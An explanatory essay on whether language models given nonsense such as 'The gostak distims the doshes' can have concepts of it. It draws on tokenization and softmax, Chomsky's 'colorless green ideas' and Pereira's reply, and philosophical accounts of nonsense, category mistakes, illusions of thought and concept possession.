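# Whether a language model given nonsense can have a concept of it

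## The question, and why a model answers nonsense in good English

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text and writes replies to what people type. It accepts any string, including nonsense. The American schoolmaster Ingraham (1903), in *Swain School Lectures*, gave an example that people still use: "The gostak distims the doshes." The small words and the endings are English, but "gostak", "distims" and "doshes" are nonwords, pronounceable made-up words with no meaning in the language. A chat assistant given this sentence will usually reply in fluent English, perhaps with a paraphrase or a polite question about gostaks. A row of nonwords with no grammar around them usually gets a fluent reply too.

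Such strings are nonsense because they have no meaning in the language they seem to belong to. Yet the model replies with ease, which suggests that it interpreted them in some way. Philosophers and cognitive scientists tend to frame the question of whether it did in terms of concepts, the components of thought that let a thinker classify, infer and form further thoughts about something. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, argued that people who understand language have the concepts it describes, in addition to any knowledge of how words pattern together. The field was divided at the time over whether a model could have them. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, of whom 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not.

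That dispute mostly concerned ordinary sentences, where it is hard to tell whether a good reply comes from understanding or from resemblance to millions of similar sentences. With nonsense, it is not even obvious what there would be to understand. But the same mechanism produces the reply in both cases, and people who understand that mechanism are much less tempted to read too much into the reply.

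### From a string to a reply

Before a language model processes text, a small program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which one common method cuts into "high" and "est". Frequent words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split. "Gostak" might become "gost" and "ak", though the exact split differs from model to model. Older systems kept one entry per word and had no entry for a word outside their list. A modern tokenizer splits such a word into smaller pieces, so the model receives "gostak" as a series of tokens, just as it does "highest", and nothing marks the word as unknown.

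Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Training gives similar lists to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The layers of the network then adjust each list based on the other tokens, so "bank" next to "money" ends up with different numbers from "bank" next to "river". In the models behind chat assistants, the layers adjust a token's list using only the tokens before it. So they adjust the lists for the pieces of "doshes" using "The gostak distims the", with the same operations they would apply to "The dog chases the cats".

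At the end of this the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a candidate *i* with score *s*ᵢ,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only three candidates and that their scores are 2, 1 and −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, and dividing each by the total gives about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Apart from rounding, these sum to one.

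Now suppose a stranger input lowers every candidate's score by ten points, to −8, −9 and −11. The probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Or suppose the scores are closer together, at 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The probabilities are then nearly equal, at about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, but they still sum to one and the program still picks a token. Softmax sets aside no probability for "this input makes no sense". A model can stop by producing a token that marks the end of a text, but that token is scored and given a probability in the same way as every other candidate.

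The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Van Duijn and colleagues write the probability of a complete sequence of words as a product of such steps:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₖ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ₋₁)

A nonsense string may have a tiny probability, just as "sat cat the" is far less probable than "the cat sat". But the probabilities of its possible continuations still sum to one. A model can therefore assign a very low probability to its input and still continue it without difficulty.

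The model answers in good English because of pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of real text and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual token more probable. Nearly all of that text is grammatical. The model's own output probably helps too. It becomes part of the input, so after a few sentences the nonsense is only a small part of the text the model is continuing, and the rest is ordinary prose that it wrote itself.

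Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text. Further training on examples of instructions and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, and developers usually add a round of training on people's preferences between answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have had more training still, much of it on mathematics and code where a program can check the result. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) gave models the openings of existing English and Czech texts to continue. Base models needed only the opening, whereas instruction-tuned models tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it unless told to continue. Given the gostak sentence alone, a base model might therefore continue it as the first line of a story or an exercise in a linguistics textbook, while an instruction-tuned model would probably treat it as a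 message from a user and try to answer it helpfully.

### The argument from fluency

The tempting line of thought goes like this:

1. The model's output is grammatical English.
2. Grammatical output requires a grasp of the input.
3. So the model grasps the input.

The premise that the output is grammatical is true often enough to accept. The weaker premise is that fluent output requires a grasp of the input. If it did, a model with no input to grasp should not be fluent, and researchers have studied models in roughly that position.

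*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) includes a condition in which base models generate from an empty string, so their output comes from the distribution they learned in pretraining. The output was not plain recitation, because its measured similarity to the training data fell as the compared passages grew longer, except in one instruction-tuned family at the greatest lengths.

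Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran a much larger test on sixteen models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, all of which had later training. They wrote 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Six were only punctuation. They also left out the chat template, the fixed markers that tell a model where a user's message begins and ends. They collected 16,000 samples of up to 4,096 tokens from each model. Most of the text was coherent, and it covered law, cooking, archaeology, fiction and many other subjects. Only 6.8% of the samples contained what Kwon and Zou count as a degenerate loop, meaning a phrase of at least ten characters that repeats at least five times in a row and takes up at least 5% of the output.

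The topics the models wrote about are more informative than their fluency. GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of cases and mathematics in another 24.6%. DeepSeek turned to religion more often than the others did, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier identified the model family from a single sample 80.4% of the time. The style of opening had some influence, as phrases like "This article presents," shifted the output towards medicine and biology. But when the input has no subject, the model supplies one that depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

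The result does not depend on writing from left to right. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, also produce fluent, grammatical English with no prompt, as the randomly chosen samples in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) show. Automatic measures of fluency can mislead, however. In the same paper, crude samplers that produced word lists or repeating loops matched or beat the trained models on two standard scores.

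Fluency does not prove that a model grasps its input, and it makes this only slightly more likely. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the 93% of Kwon and Zou's samples that did not loop as a rough stand-in for how often a model writes acceptable prose when given almost no information, and suppose that a model which grasped its input would always do so. Then a fluent reply should raise a person's confidence that the model grasps the input from 50% to about 52%. These figures are only illustrative, but no plausible adjustment would make fluency strong evidence.

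Fluency is decent evidence that a model has learned how English is put together. Mitchell and Krakauer distinguish formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce well-formed language, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. In 2022 they concluded that models had the first and lacked the second, but the models of that time were much weaker, and the distinction has held up better than the conclusion. They also note that inferring functional competence from formal competence is usually called the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that convinced people it understood them.

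### Output that follows the input

Better evidence would be output that changes with the input in a way that fits a meaning. A model could reply fluently to a single string without using it, but it would be much less likely to produce a fitting pattern of replies across carefully altered strings that way.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took a recent Reddit post from someone in the Netherlands who had bought *ontbijtspek*, a breakfast bacon, and wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. They replaced most of the content words with random nonwords and asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to translate the result into English. The model produced a post about whether MSG, the flavour enhancer, is safe to eat in the United States. They then replaced one nonword, "Splud", with "Netherlands". This time the translation was about *rookvlees*,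 a smoked beef that the writer had found beside the ham and salami in a supermarket and had eaten before reading the label. The product, the shop and the languages in which the writer had searched for an answer all changed to suit the Netherlands. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is a single example that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose, and the word they put in was a real one, so it leaves open how much the nonwords contributed.

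Another design keeps the odd material fixed and changes what the prompt says about it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used rare pairs of letters. In one condition, the pairs merely appeared in the prompt, and the model had to write an ordinary English story. In the other, the prompt described the same pairs as the morphemes, or meaningful parts, of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Four of the five models used the pairs differently in the two conditions, even before the researchers removed stray English from the output; Llama's results were not reliably distinguishable. Models that only echoed their prompts should have given similar results in both conditions. Mere exposure to the pairs still had a detectable effect on every model, so echoing explains part of the results. The experiment shows sensitivity to the role a prompt gives a string, but it does not show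 that the string means anything to the model.

Output can also fit a meaning for the wrong reason. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict which option was correct, and when researchers altered the test to remove those cues, BERT's performance dropped to roughly the level of guessing. More variation of the same kind can check for this problem. Researchers can change the suspected cue while keeping the meaning fixed, then change the meaning while keeping the cue fixed, and see whether the output follows the cue or the meaning.

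### Three questions about one string

"Does the model have a concept of it?" is ambiguous when "it" is a piece of nonsense, and the answers come apart.

We can ask three different questions about a model given a string of nonsense. The question of meaning is whether the model has a concept of what the string means. For "The gostak distims the doshes", this question may have a false presupposition, because the sentence may mean nothing. The question of the string is whether the model has a concept of the string as an object, in this case one with five words, two of which are "the". The question of nonsense is whether the model has a concept of the string's being nonsense. A traveller looking at a sign in an unfamiliar language can copy it and count its words without knowing what it says, and may wrongly take it for gibberish.

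Philosophers have long kept these apart by distinguishing between using a word and mentioning it. Swartz (1997), in *Use/Mention Distinction*, illustrates this with two sentences. "Science begins with curiosity" uses the word "science" to talk about science. "Science begins with the nineteenth letter of the English alphabet" is nonsense if read literally, because only the word begins with a letter. Putting quotation marks around "science" fixes the sentence, which then mentions the word. Davidson (1979) says that an expression that would be used in a normal context is mentioned when it stands in quotation marks or a device that serves the same purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this is not a definition, since "mention" is no clearer than the intuitive distinction it is supposed to explain, but the intuition is enough for clear cases.

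Nonwords clearly show the difference between mentioning a word and using it. "'Gostak' has six letters" is true, and anyone can see that without knowing what a gostak is, because mentioning a word doesn't require knowing its meaning. "A gostak has six legs" is neither true nor false, because "gostak" has no meaning for the speaker to use. So the answer to the question of the string can be yes even when there is no meaning for the question of meaning to be about. The question of nonsense is also about the word itself, but it involves more than letters and length. To think that "gostak" means nothing in English, a thinker needs some idea of what it is for a word to mean something in English.

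A person who reads "gostak" sees six letters, but a language model receives the embeddings of two or three tokens. A token's embedding does not explicitly list its letters, so a model that counts them correctly must have learned from elsewhere in its training which letters each token contains.

The distinction also helps classify models' replies. "The gostak is whatever distims the doshes" uses the nonwords, and a model can produce it just by rearranging the grammar. "'Gostak' isn't an English word; did you make it up?" mentions one, and sounds much more knowledgeable. But training could attach that remark to any odd-looking input, in which case it would show only that the model writes fluent English. One way to check is to replace "gostak" with a rare but real word and see whether the model still asks if it was made up.

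## Kinds of nonsense, and whether they contain anything to grasp

"The gostak distims the doshes" means nothing because three of its words mean nothing. Strings can also lack meaning in other ways, and each leaves a reader or a model something different to interpret.

### What survives in each kind

Random characters contain the least to grasp. "Xq vbnfk wpzt" has a length and a count for each letter, but if someone drew the letters independently and with equal probability, knowing one letter does not help predict the next. In English, knowing one letter does help, and common words such as "the" and "and" recur. Codebreakers look for such repetitions to tell a message from noise.

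A single nonword such as "zawk" follows the sound patterns of English, so speakers can pronounce it and hear that it resembles "hawk" and "squawk". Sound alone can suggest an image. Arjomand's *The Puzzle of Imagining Nonsense* cites studies from around the world in which people tended to match "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones. But nothing determines whether "zawk" names a thing, an action or a quality.

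In the Jabberwocky sentence "The gostak distims the doshes," the grammar shows that "gostak" is a singular noun and that the gostak does something to more than one dosh. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, suggested that a competent language user should be able to answer "who did what to whom" questions about each clause of a text. Any English speaker can answer them for the gostak sentence, so this ability does not require knowing what the content words mean. A Jabberwockified text is a real text whose content words someone has replaced with nonwords, so its sentences also have an original to recover.

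Word salad, by contrast, keeps the meanings of its words but loses their grammar. The philosopher Ofra Magidor's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Category Mistakes*, gives the example "Rides boy the on". A reader can often still tell what word salad is about. Pereira pointed out that the most successful search systems of his time ignored word order and counted words, because a passage containing "stocks", "bonds" and "bank" is probably about finance in whatever order they come. But without grammar, a reader can't tell from "bit man dog the the" who bit whom.

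Category mistakes use real words and correct grammar. "The number two is blue" is still odd, and Magidor notes that it is odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is merely false, and from "The ran this", which is ungrammatical. Category mistakes are hard to define. A typical dictionary definition, giving a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category, is too broad. It also covers "Two is odd", which gives the number two a quality that only odd numbers have but is just false. Context matters as well, since "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake only to people who assume that all priests are men.

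Finally, some strings look like nonsense only because they are in code. "Uif dbu tbu po uif nbu" is "The cat sat on the mat" with every letter moved one place along the alphabet. A reader who has the key can recover the whole sentence. Even without the key, a reader can see that "uif" occurs twice and that "dbu", "tbu" and "nbu" end in the same two letters. Unnatural strings are similar to code, in that they look like noise to people but models recover a given sentence from them. They come from a computer search rather than from a cipher that someone designed.

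A reader can't always tell from a string which of these kinds it belongs to. Suppose a cipher shifts each letter by its own secret amount. Then "QXV" decodes to "CAT" if the amounts are 14, 23 and 2, and to "DOG" if they are 13, 9 and 15. It could also be three letters that someone drew from a bag. Whether "QXV" contains anything to understand depends on how it was produced.

### Chomsky's sentence and its reversal

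In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky famously compared the category mistake "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the word salad "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which has the same words in reverse order. He assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model of grammar would have to rule out both as equally remote from English. Since only the first is grammatical, he argued, statistics could not explain what speakers know about grammar.

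Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, wrote that Chomsky's remarks ended interest in probabilistic methods for studying syntax. But Pereira pointed out that Chomsky's argument depends on an unstated assumption, that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. A model does this if it sets each probability equal to an observed frequency, but such a model fits its sample too closely and predicts new text badly. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing, which reserves some probability for events that have not been observed. Good published one such method, which he owed partly to Alan Turing, in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

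Pereira then tested the claim with a model far simpler than any chat assistant. Like a modern language model, it multiplies the probabilities of successive words, but each probability depends only on the previous word.

To estimate the chance that the word *y* follows the word *x*, the model goes through a small number of hidden classes *c*:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_c P(*y* | *c*) × P(*c* | *x*)

Training finds whatever unlabelled classes best predict the text, and these classes let the model generalise from word pairs in its training text to pairs that never appeared there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word after "green" comes from a class consisting mostly of nouns 60% of the time, and that "ideas" makes up one in a thousand words of that class. If no other class contributes, "ideas" follows "green" with probability 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.0006. Suppose also that the word after "ideas" comes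 from a class of adjectives only 2% of the time, and that "green" makes up one in 500 of those. The reverse order then has probability 0.02 × 0.002, or 0.00004. The model therefore gives "green ideas" fifteen times the probability of "ideas green", although neither pair appeared in its training text.

The classes also make the model small. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a separate probability for every ordered pair would require 100 million numbers, whereas a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000.

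Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text and found that Chomsky's sentence was about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. If the two opening words were equally common, that would be an average factor of about 21 for each of the four word pairs. A search system that only counted words would have found no difference between the two strings.

Pereira's calculation refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. It does not show that probability and grammaticality are the same thing, because a long grammatical sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical string. Manning records another of Chomsky's objections, that "New York" turns up more often than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to language. Linguists were still arguing about the wider issue in 2018, when Sprouse, Yankama and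 colleagues responded in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* to a proposal to base a theory of grammar on the probabilities of strings.

Pereira's model had only 16 word classes and a memory of one word, and nobody would credit it with a concept of sleep, ideas or nonsense. So if a modern language model handles a category mistake differently from a word salad, that alone is no evidence that it has such concepts either. Finding out whether models can also judge that a sentence is nonsense requires different tests.

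### A clash of meanings, or a missing one

Philosophers had been arguing for decades about what makes a sentence nonsense when Chomsky called his sentence nonsensical, as though this were obvious. The philosophers' accounts differ on whether a nonsensical sentence contains anything to grasp.

In *Überwindung der Metaphysik durch logische Analyse der Sprache* ("Overcoming Metaphysics through the Logical Analysis of Language", 1932), Carnap distinguished two ways an apparent statement can fail to mean anything. It may contain a meaningless word, or it may combine meaningful words in a way that makes no sense, as in "Caesar is a prime number". Carnap believed that a statement asserts only what people could verify, so he counted "the Absolute" and much other metaphysical vocabulary as meaningless.

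Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", used such mistakes to tell categories apart. He inferred that Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories because "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake and "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not. Bertrand Russell's treatment of a paradox about sets influenced him. If the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Russell proposed that "is a member of itself" cannot meaningfully apply to a set, in which case nobody can state the paradox. Ryle hoped to dispose of the mind-body problem in a similar way.

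On this picture, a nonsensical sentence can have meaningful parts that do not fit together. Conant (2000), in *Elucidation and Nonsense in Frege and Early Wittgenstein*, calls this the substantial conception of nonsense, because it allows some nonsense to express a thought, though a logically incoherent one. He contrasts it with the austere conception, on which all nonsense is, from a logical point of view, mere gibberish. Conant finds the austere conception in the *Tractatus*, where Ludwig Wittgenstein writes that "every possible proposition is legitimately constructed" and that if one has no sense, we must have failed to give a meaning to some part of it. Wittgenstein's example is "Socrates is identical". The word "identical" has a meaning in "These coins are identical", but nobody has given it a meaning as a quality of one man alone, so it has no more meaning in "Socrates is identical"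 than "zawk" has in "Socrates is zawk".

The austere view draws on the logician Gottlob Frege's principle that we should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a proposition. Suppose someone says that "The number two is blue" expresses no proposition because "two" and "blue" clash. They can clash only if "two" means the number in that sentence. But if a word gets its meaning from what it contributes to a proposition, and there is no proposition here, as this person says, then "two" contributes nothing and has no meaning that could clash with "blue". Cora Diamond defended this approach in "What Nonsense Might Be" (1981), and her stock example of gibberish is "piggly wiggle tiggle".

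Most people feel that "The number two is blue" is a different sort of thing from "piggly wiggle tiggle". Defenders of the austere view can reply that the difference is psychological, because the words of the first remind us of sentences in which they do have meanings. McManus (2014) doubts that the psychology available on this reading can explain why philosophical confusions seem as intelligible as they do. Wawrzyniak (2024) proposes that philosophical nonsense differs from gibberish in an important way that is not psychological, but denies that philosophical utterances are nonsense because of what they say. P. M. S. Hacker, in *Wittgenstein, Carnap and the new american Wittgensteinians* (2003), objects that Conant misrepresents both Wittgenstein and Carnap. This historical dispute matters less here, since the argument from Frege's principle could be sound whoever first believed it.

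The two conceptions have different implications for language models. If meanings can clash, a thinker can grasp what the parts of "The number two is blue" mean and see that they do not fit together. A model that had the concepts of the number two and of blue but missed the clash would fall short of what people do. If the austere view is correct, there is no clash to miss. A person or a model could notice that some sign has no meaning in that position, or could give it one, but the sentence expresses no faulty thought for them to understand.

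On both conceptions, the gostak sentence contains nothing to grasp beyond its grammar, because its content words have no meanings, and so none that could clash. The two conceptions differ only over strings made of real words.

### Whether category mistakes are nonsense at all

Many linguists and philosophers still regard category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless, though others have always disagreed. The philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed the view as "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Chomsky abandoned it in 1965, arguing that such sentences are ungrammatical. He proposed that the grammar marks each noun with features such as "animate" and that a verb like "admire" requires an animate subject, which rules out "Sincerity admires the boy". Magidor objects that the features would have to become absurdly specific. Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, and using it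 for dates is a category mistake, so the grammar would need a feature for being a grape.

Magidor holds that category mistakes are meaningful, and the entry gives strong arguments against the opposite view. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is an ordinary sentence when the speaker is thinking about a pen, but it is odd in the way a category mistake is when the speaker is thinking about the number two. The sentence's general meaning does not depend on what the speaker is thinking about, so it must be meaningful in both cases. People can also report category mistakes. "John dreamt that the number two is green" reports a strange dream, whereas "John dreamt that rides boy the on" does not report anything. If the meaning of the whole report comes from the meanings of its parts, then "the number two is green" must have a meaning.

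Another argument that category mistakes have meanings starts from how a theory of meaning works. Suppose the theory assigns an object to each name and, to each predicate, a function that gives "true" or "false" for any object. It handles "Desky is green", where Desky is a desk, by applying the function for "green" to the desk, and "Two is prime" by applying the function for "prime" to the number two. The same rules let it apply the function for "green" to the number two, so "Two is green" is also true or false. A theorist who wants category mistakes to be meaningless must add something that blocks exactly those combinations. This challenges the theorist but doesn't prove that category mistakes have meanings, because the principle that meanings come from parts does not guarantee that every grammatical combination of parts has a meaning.

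Figurative language raises a similar problem. A critic can call a poem pregnant and mean that it is rich in ideas. According to Paul Grice's influential account of metaphor, the audience works out the figurative meaning by noticing that the literal one would be an unsuitable thing to say. If so, "The poem is pregnant" must have a literal meaning for the audience to reject.

Some philosophers accept that category mistakes have a meaning but deny that they express a proposition, the thing that a person believes or asserts. Others accept that they express a proposition but deny that it is true or false. Timothy Williamson argues against this second view from two natural principles, that the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*, and that it is false if and only if not *p*. Suppose the proposition is neither. It is not true, so not *p*. It is not false, so not not *p*. These conclusions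 contradict each other, so anyone who believes in propositions without a truth value must give up one of the principles. Some philosophers would do so anyway because of the liar paradox.

These positions differ in how much they leave a thinker to grasp. If a category mistake has a meaning but expresses no proposition, one can understand the sentence, but there is no thought to have. If it expresses a proposition, there is a complete thought, whether or not it is true. Either way, a model could understand the sentence much as people do, and failing to understand it would count against the model. (Whether anyone with the concepts of two and blue must be able to combine them depends on what having a concept requires.) Treating a model's replies to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as replies to nonsense is therefore risky, and nonwords give a cleaner test.

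### Thinking that one is thinking something

Nobody who reads the gostak sentence believes they know what a gostak is. Nonsense is more troublesome when people take it for sense. Cappelen (2013), in *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought*, defines nonsense as a sentence or utterance that fails to have or express content. He concentrates on cases in which the sentence has no content, the speaker asserts nothing by uttering it, and the speaker has no thought of the kind the sentence seems to express. He calls this last failure an illusion of thought, borrowing from the philosopher Gareth Evans.

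Competent adults can fail to express a thought they believe they have, because much of our language works by deference. People use words they cannot define, intending them to mean whatever they mean among those who know. This can fail when there is nothing to defer to. In Cappelen's example, someone says "Bob is nice", meaning by "Bob" whoever the community calls Bob, and fails to pick anyone out because the community calls thousands of people and animals Bob. Cappelen also discusses François Recanati's claim that followers of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, under whom Recanati had studied, used certain terms to mean whatever Lacan meant by them, and that Lacan had not meant anything. If this is right, many people wrote and discussed papers without expressing the thoughts they believed they had. Cappelen stresses that establishing any such case would take detailed historical work.

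According to one argument, illusions of thought are impossible. To be under an illusion is to believe something false, and here the false belief would have to be "I was thinking that *p*", where *p* is the piece of nonsense. But a sentence containing nonsense is presumably nonsense too, and so cannot be false. Cappelen's preferred reply is that the thinker instead falsely believes "That was a thought", which points to a mental event without repeating its supposed content. This seems to be enough for an illusion, since a person can be wrong about whether a noise in the next room was a sentence without being able to repeat it.

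Åsa Wikforss raises a different worry. People seem to reason with these supposed thoughts and act on them, so if there was no thought, something else must explain the action. Cappelen answers that false beliefs about one's own mind can explain it. A philosopher writes down a nonsensical sentence because he believes that a mental event was a thought and that the sentence expresses it, and he wants to tell others. His beliefs and his desire have content, though the mental event does not.

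Cappelen argues that no leading theory of meaning makes speakers infallible about whether they mean anything. If meaning depends on use, speakers can be wrong about their own habits of use, and they have some habits even with the empty word "Blahbedy". They can also be wrong about convention or a word's history, if meaning depends on those. *Saying Nothing and Thinking Nothing* also defends the possibility of illusions of thought. Ian Dearden is a sceptic. According to Humphries's (2013) review of his book, *Ian Dearden. Do Philosophers Talk Nonsense?*, he calls the belief in such mistakes "nonsensicalism" and regards it as an unexamined assumption in much twentieth-century philosophy. Cappelen's argument makes the mistakes possible on a wide range of theories, but his examples are less secure, because a philosopher who thinks that some content is always in the head can say that Lacan's followers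 were thinking something, if only something vague.

If illusions of thought occur, Cappelen says, they are just like real thoughts "from the inside". A person's sincere feeling of having understood a sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that there was anything to understand, and a model's statement that it has understood one can hardly be better evidence. He adds that real thoughts always accompany the illusion. In the case of the gostak sentence, these thoughts are all about the words and the speaker. Someone who takes the sentence for a report from some unfamiliar trade may correctly think that it has five words, that the speaker believes it, and that whatever the doshes are, the speaker thinks the gostak distims them.

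The gostak sentence has no meaning, so people have no concept of what it means, and a model's lack of one is not a special defect of models. The same is true of random characters, nonwords and Jabberwocky sentences with no hidden original. But coded messages and Jabberwockified texts have a meaning to recover, and category mistakes are meaningful too if Magidor is right, so a model with no concept of what these mean is missing something.

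### Alice and the slithy toves

Yet nonsense does put something into people's heads. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Alice reads the poem "Jabberwocky" and says that it seems to fill her head with ideas, though she doesn't know exactly what they are. It is clear to her that somebody killed something. She is right, and she could have got that from the real words, since the poem has a sword in it and a creature that ends up dead. It is harder to explain how anyone can imagine "slithy toves" when the words mean nothing.

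Arjomand distinguishes imagining something from responding imaginatively to a phrase. When asked to imagine John Green, people who know of the novelist will picture a man with glasses. Someone who has never heard of him may picture the colour green. That person has not imagined John Green, but the response is not arbitrary, because the name brought to mind green rather than yellow. With "slithy toves" only the second kind of response is possible, because nothing would count as a slithy tove. A reader may still picture slimy toads because of the sound of the words, their resemblance to real ones, their position as adjective and noun, and what readers expect of a fantasy poem.

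Later in the book, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that "brillig" means four o'clock in the afternoon. On the austere view, he is giving the word a meaning it lacked when she first read it, which is the only way to turn nonsense into sense. His explanation therefore does not show that the poem made sense all along.

Arjomand also argues that some responses to nonsense are better than others. A slithering snake or a slippery eel suits the ominous mood of "Jabberwocky" in a way that a squeaky balloon animal does not. This complicates the search for evidence about models, because a reply can fit nonsense by matching its sound, grammar and genre, even if there is no meaning to match. A reply that fits its input is still more informative than a merely fluent one. But if a model writes about slimy creatures when given "slithy toves" and spiky ones when given "kiki toves", it may be following the input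 closely through association alone.

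## What having a concept requires

A reader may picture slimy toads on reading "slithy toves", but association alone can produce that response, and having a concept takes more. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed. Some focus on what a thinker can do, such as sorting things and forming new thoughts about them. Others focus on the inferences in which a word is used. Others point out that people can have concepts they barely understand by relying on someone who understands them better. These philosophers all had meaningful words in mind, and their accounts are somewhat harder to apply to "gostak" and "zawk".

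### Sorting, inferring and recombining

In a 1992 book, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke identified concepts by their possession conditions, meaning what a thinker must be able to do to have them. *Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his principle that a correct account of grasping a concept determines everything about the concept's nature. The principle would be trivial if the condition for having a concept could simply be having it, so the condition must be informative.

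On Peacocke's account, for example, to have the concept of conjunction, which "and" expresses, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*, and to infer each part from "*p* and *q*". These inferences must be primitively compelling, which means the thinker accepts them because of their form and not because of some further argument. Someone who accepts "It is raining and it is cold, so it is cold" only because they have just been outside does not meet this condition. Peacocke also distinguishes between concepts that apply to the same things. "Circular" and "locus of coplanar points equidistant from a given point" apply to the same shapes but express different concepts, since a child can recognise circles without knowing the definition.

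A possession condition for "gostak" is hard to write. If researchers showed people photographs and asked them to pick out the gostak, people might agree, as they do about "kiki". But no choice would be correct, so they would not be sorting gostaks from other things. Anyone will infer "Something distims the doshes" from "The gostak distims the doshes", but they will infer "Something heats the cups" from "The kettle heats the cups" for the same reason. A condition that mentions only such inferences would not distinguish "gostak" from "kettle". Readers can't draw any such inferences from "zawk", because they don't know whether it is a noun.

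*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) objects that Peacocke's account is circular and relies on a dubious distinction between inferences that make up a concept and inferences that rest on factual beliefs. It is hard to say whether inferring "animal" from "dog" is part of having the concept of a dog or just reflects a well-known fact about dogs. But this difficulty does not support the case for having a concept of "gostak", because no inferences of either kind are specific to that word.

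Peacocke later gave truth and reference a larger role in explaining what it is to grasp a concept, according to a review of *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. "Gostak" refers to nothing, but that alone doesn't rule out having a concept of it, since "unicorn" refers to nothing either and people plainly have the concept of a unicorn. But they know what an animal would have to be like to be a unicorn, whereas nobody knows what would make something a gostak.

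Gareth Evans, from whom Cappelen borrowed the phrase "illusion of thought", proposed a more general requirement in 1982, known as the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau's *Varieties of the generality constraint* quotes his formulation, which says that a subject who can think that *a* is *F* must have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* the subject has a conception of. Evans meant the same to hold when the object changes, so the subject must also be able to think that *b* is *F*. Someone who can think that Fido is hungry and that Tibbles is asleep must be able to think that Fido is asleep.

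The generality constraint distinguishes thinking from memorising. A thinker with concepts of ten individuals and twenty properties can combine them to form 200 simple thoughts, and acquiring a concept of an eleventh individual lets them form twenty more at once. Someone who had only memorised 200 sentences would have to learn each of the next twenty separately.

Evans restricted the constraint to predicates that suit the category of their subject, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues against this restriction because sentences that cross categories can still support inferences. For example, "Caesar is a prime number" and "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" together imply that a prime number crossed the Rubicon. Hearers use such inferences to interpret metaphors like "Life's but a walking shadow", and Camp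 sees no good reason to deny that sentences which support them have truth conditions. If she is right, anyone with the concepts of two and of blue should be able to think that two is blue. A model that could handle "Two is prime" and "The sky is blue" but could do nothing with "Two is blue" would then have a gap in its concepts, whereas under Evans's restriction this failure would not count as a gap.

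Recombining the word "gostak" is easy. "The gostak is asleep" and "My sister met the gostak" are good English, and a language model can produce thousands more such sentences. Clapp and Duhau find Evans's formulation open on three points: what kind of ability the thinker needs, how many of the possible recombinations it must cover and which ones, and what it takes to entertain a thought. Whether recombining "gostak" satisfies the constraint depends on the third. Readers can entertain the thought that the gostak is asleep if they only have to recognise that the sentence is the sort of thing that could be true, but not if they have to grasp what would make it true.

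Both the undemanding and the demanding standards are unsatisfactory. Clapp and Duhau warn that a constraint with undemanding readings on all three points may be trivial. But they also cite Charles Travis's argument that if entertaining a thought requires grasping the truth conditions of its relevant recombinations, normal people fail to entertain many thoughts. A reasonable middle course is to require that the thinker can tell some situations in which the thought would be true from some in which it would be false. People can do this for "The kettle is hot" even if they can't state its exact truth conditions, but nobody can do it for "That is a gostak".

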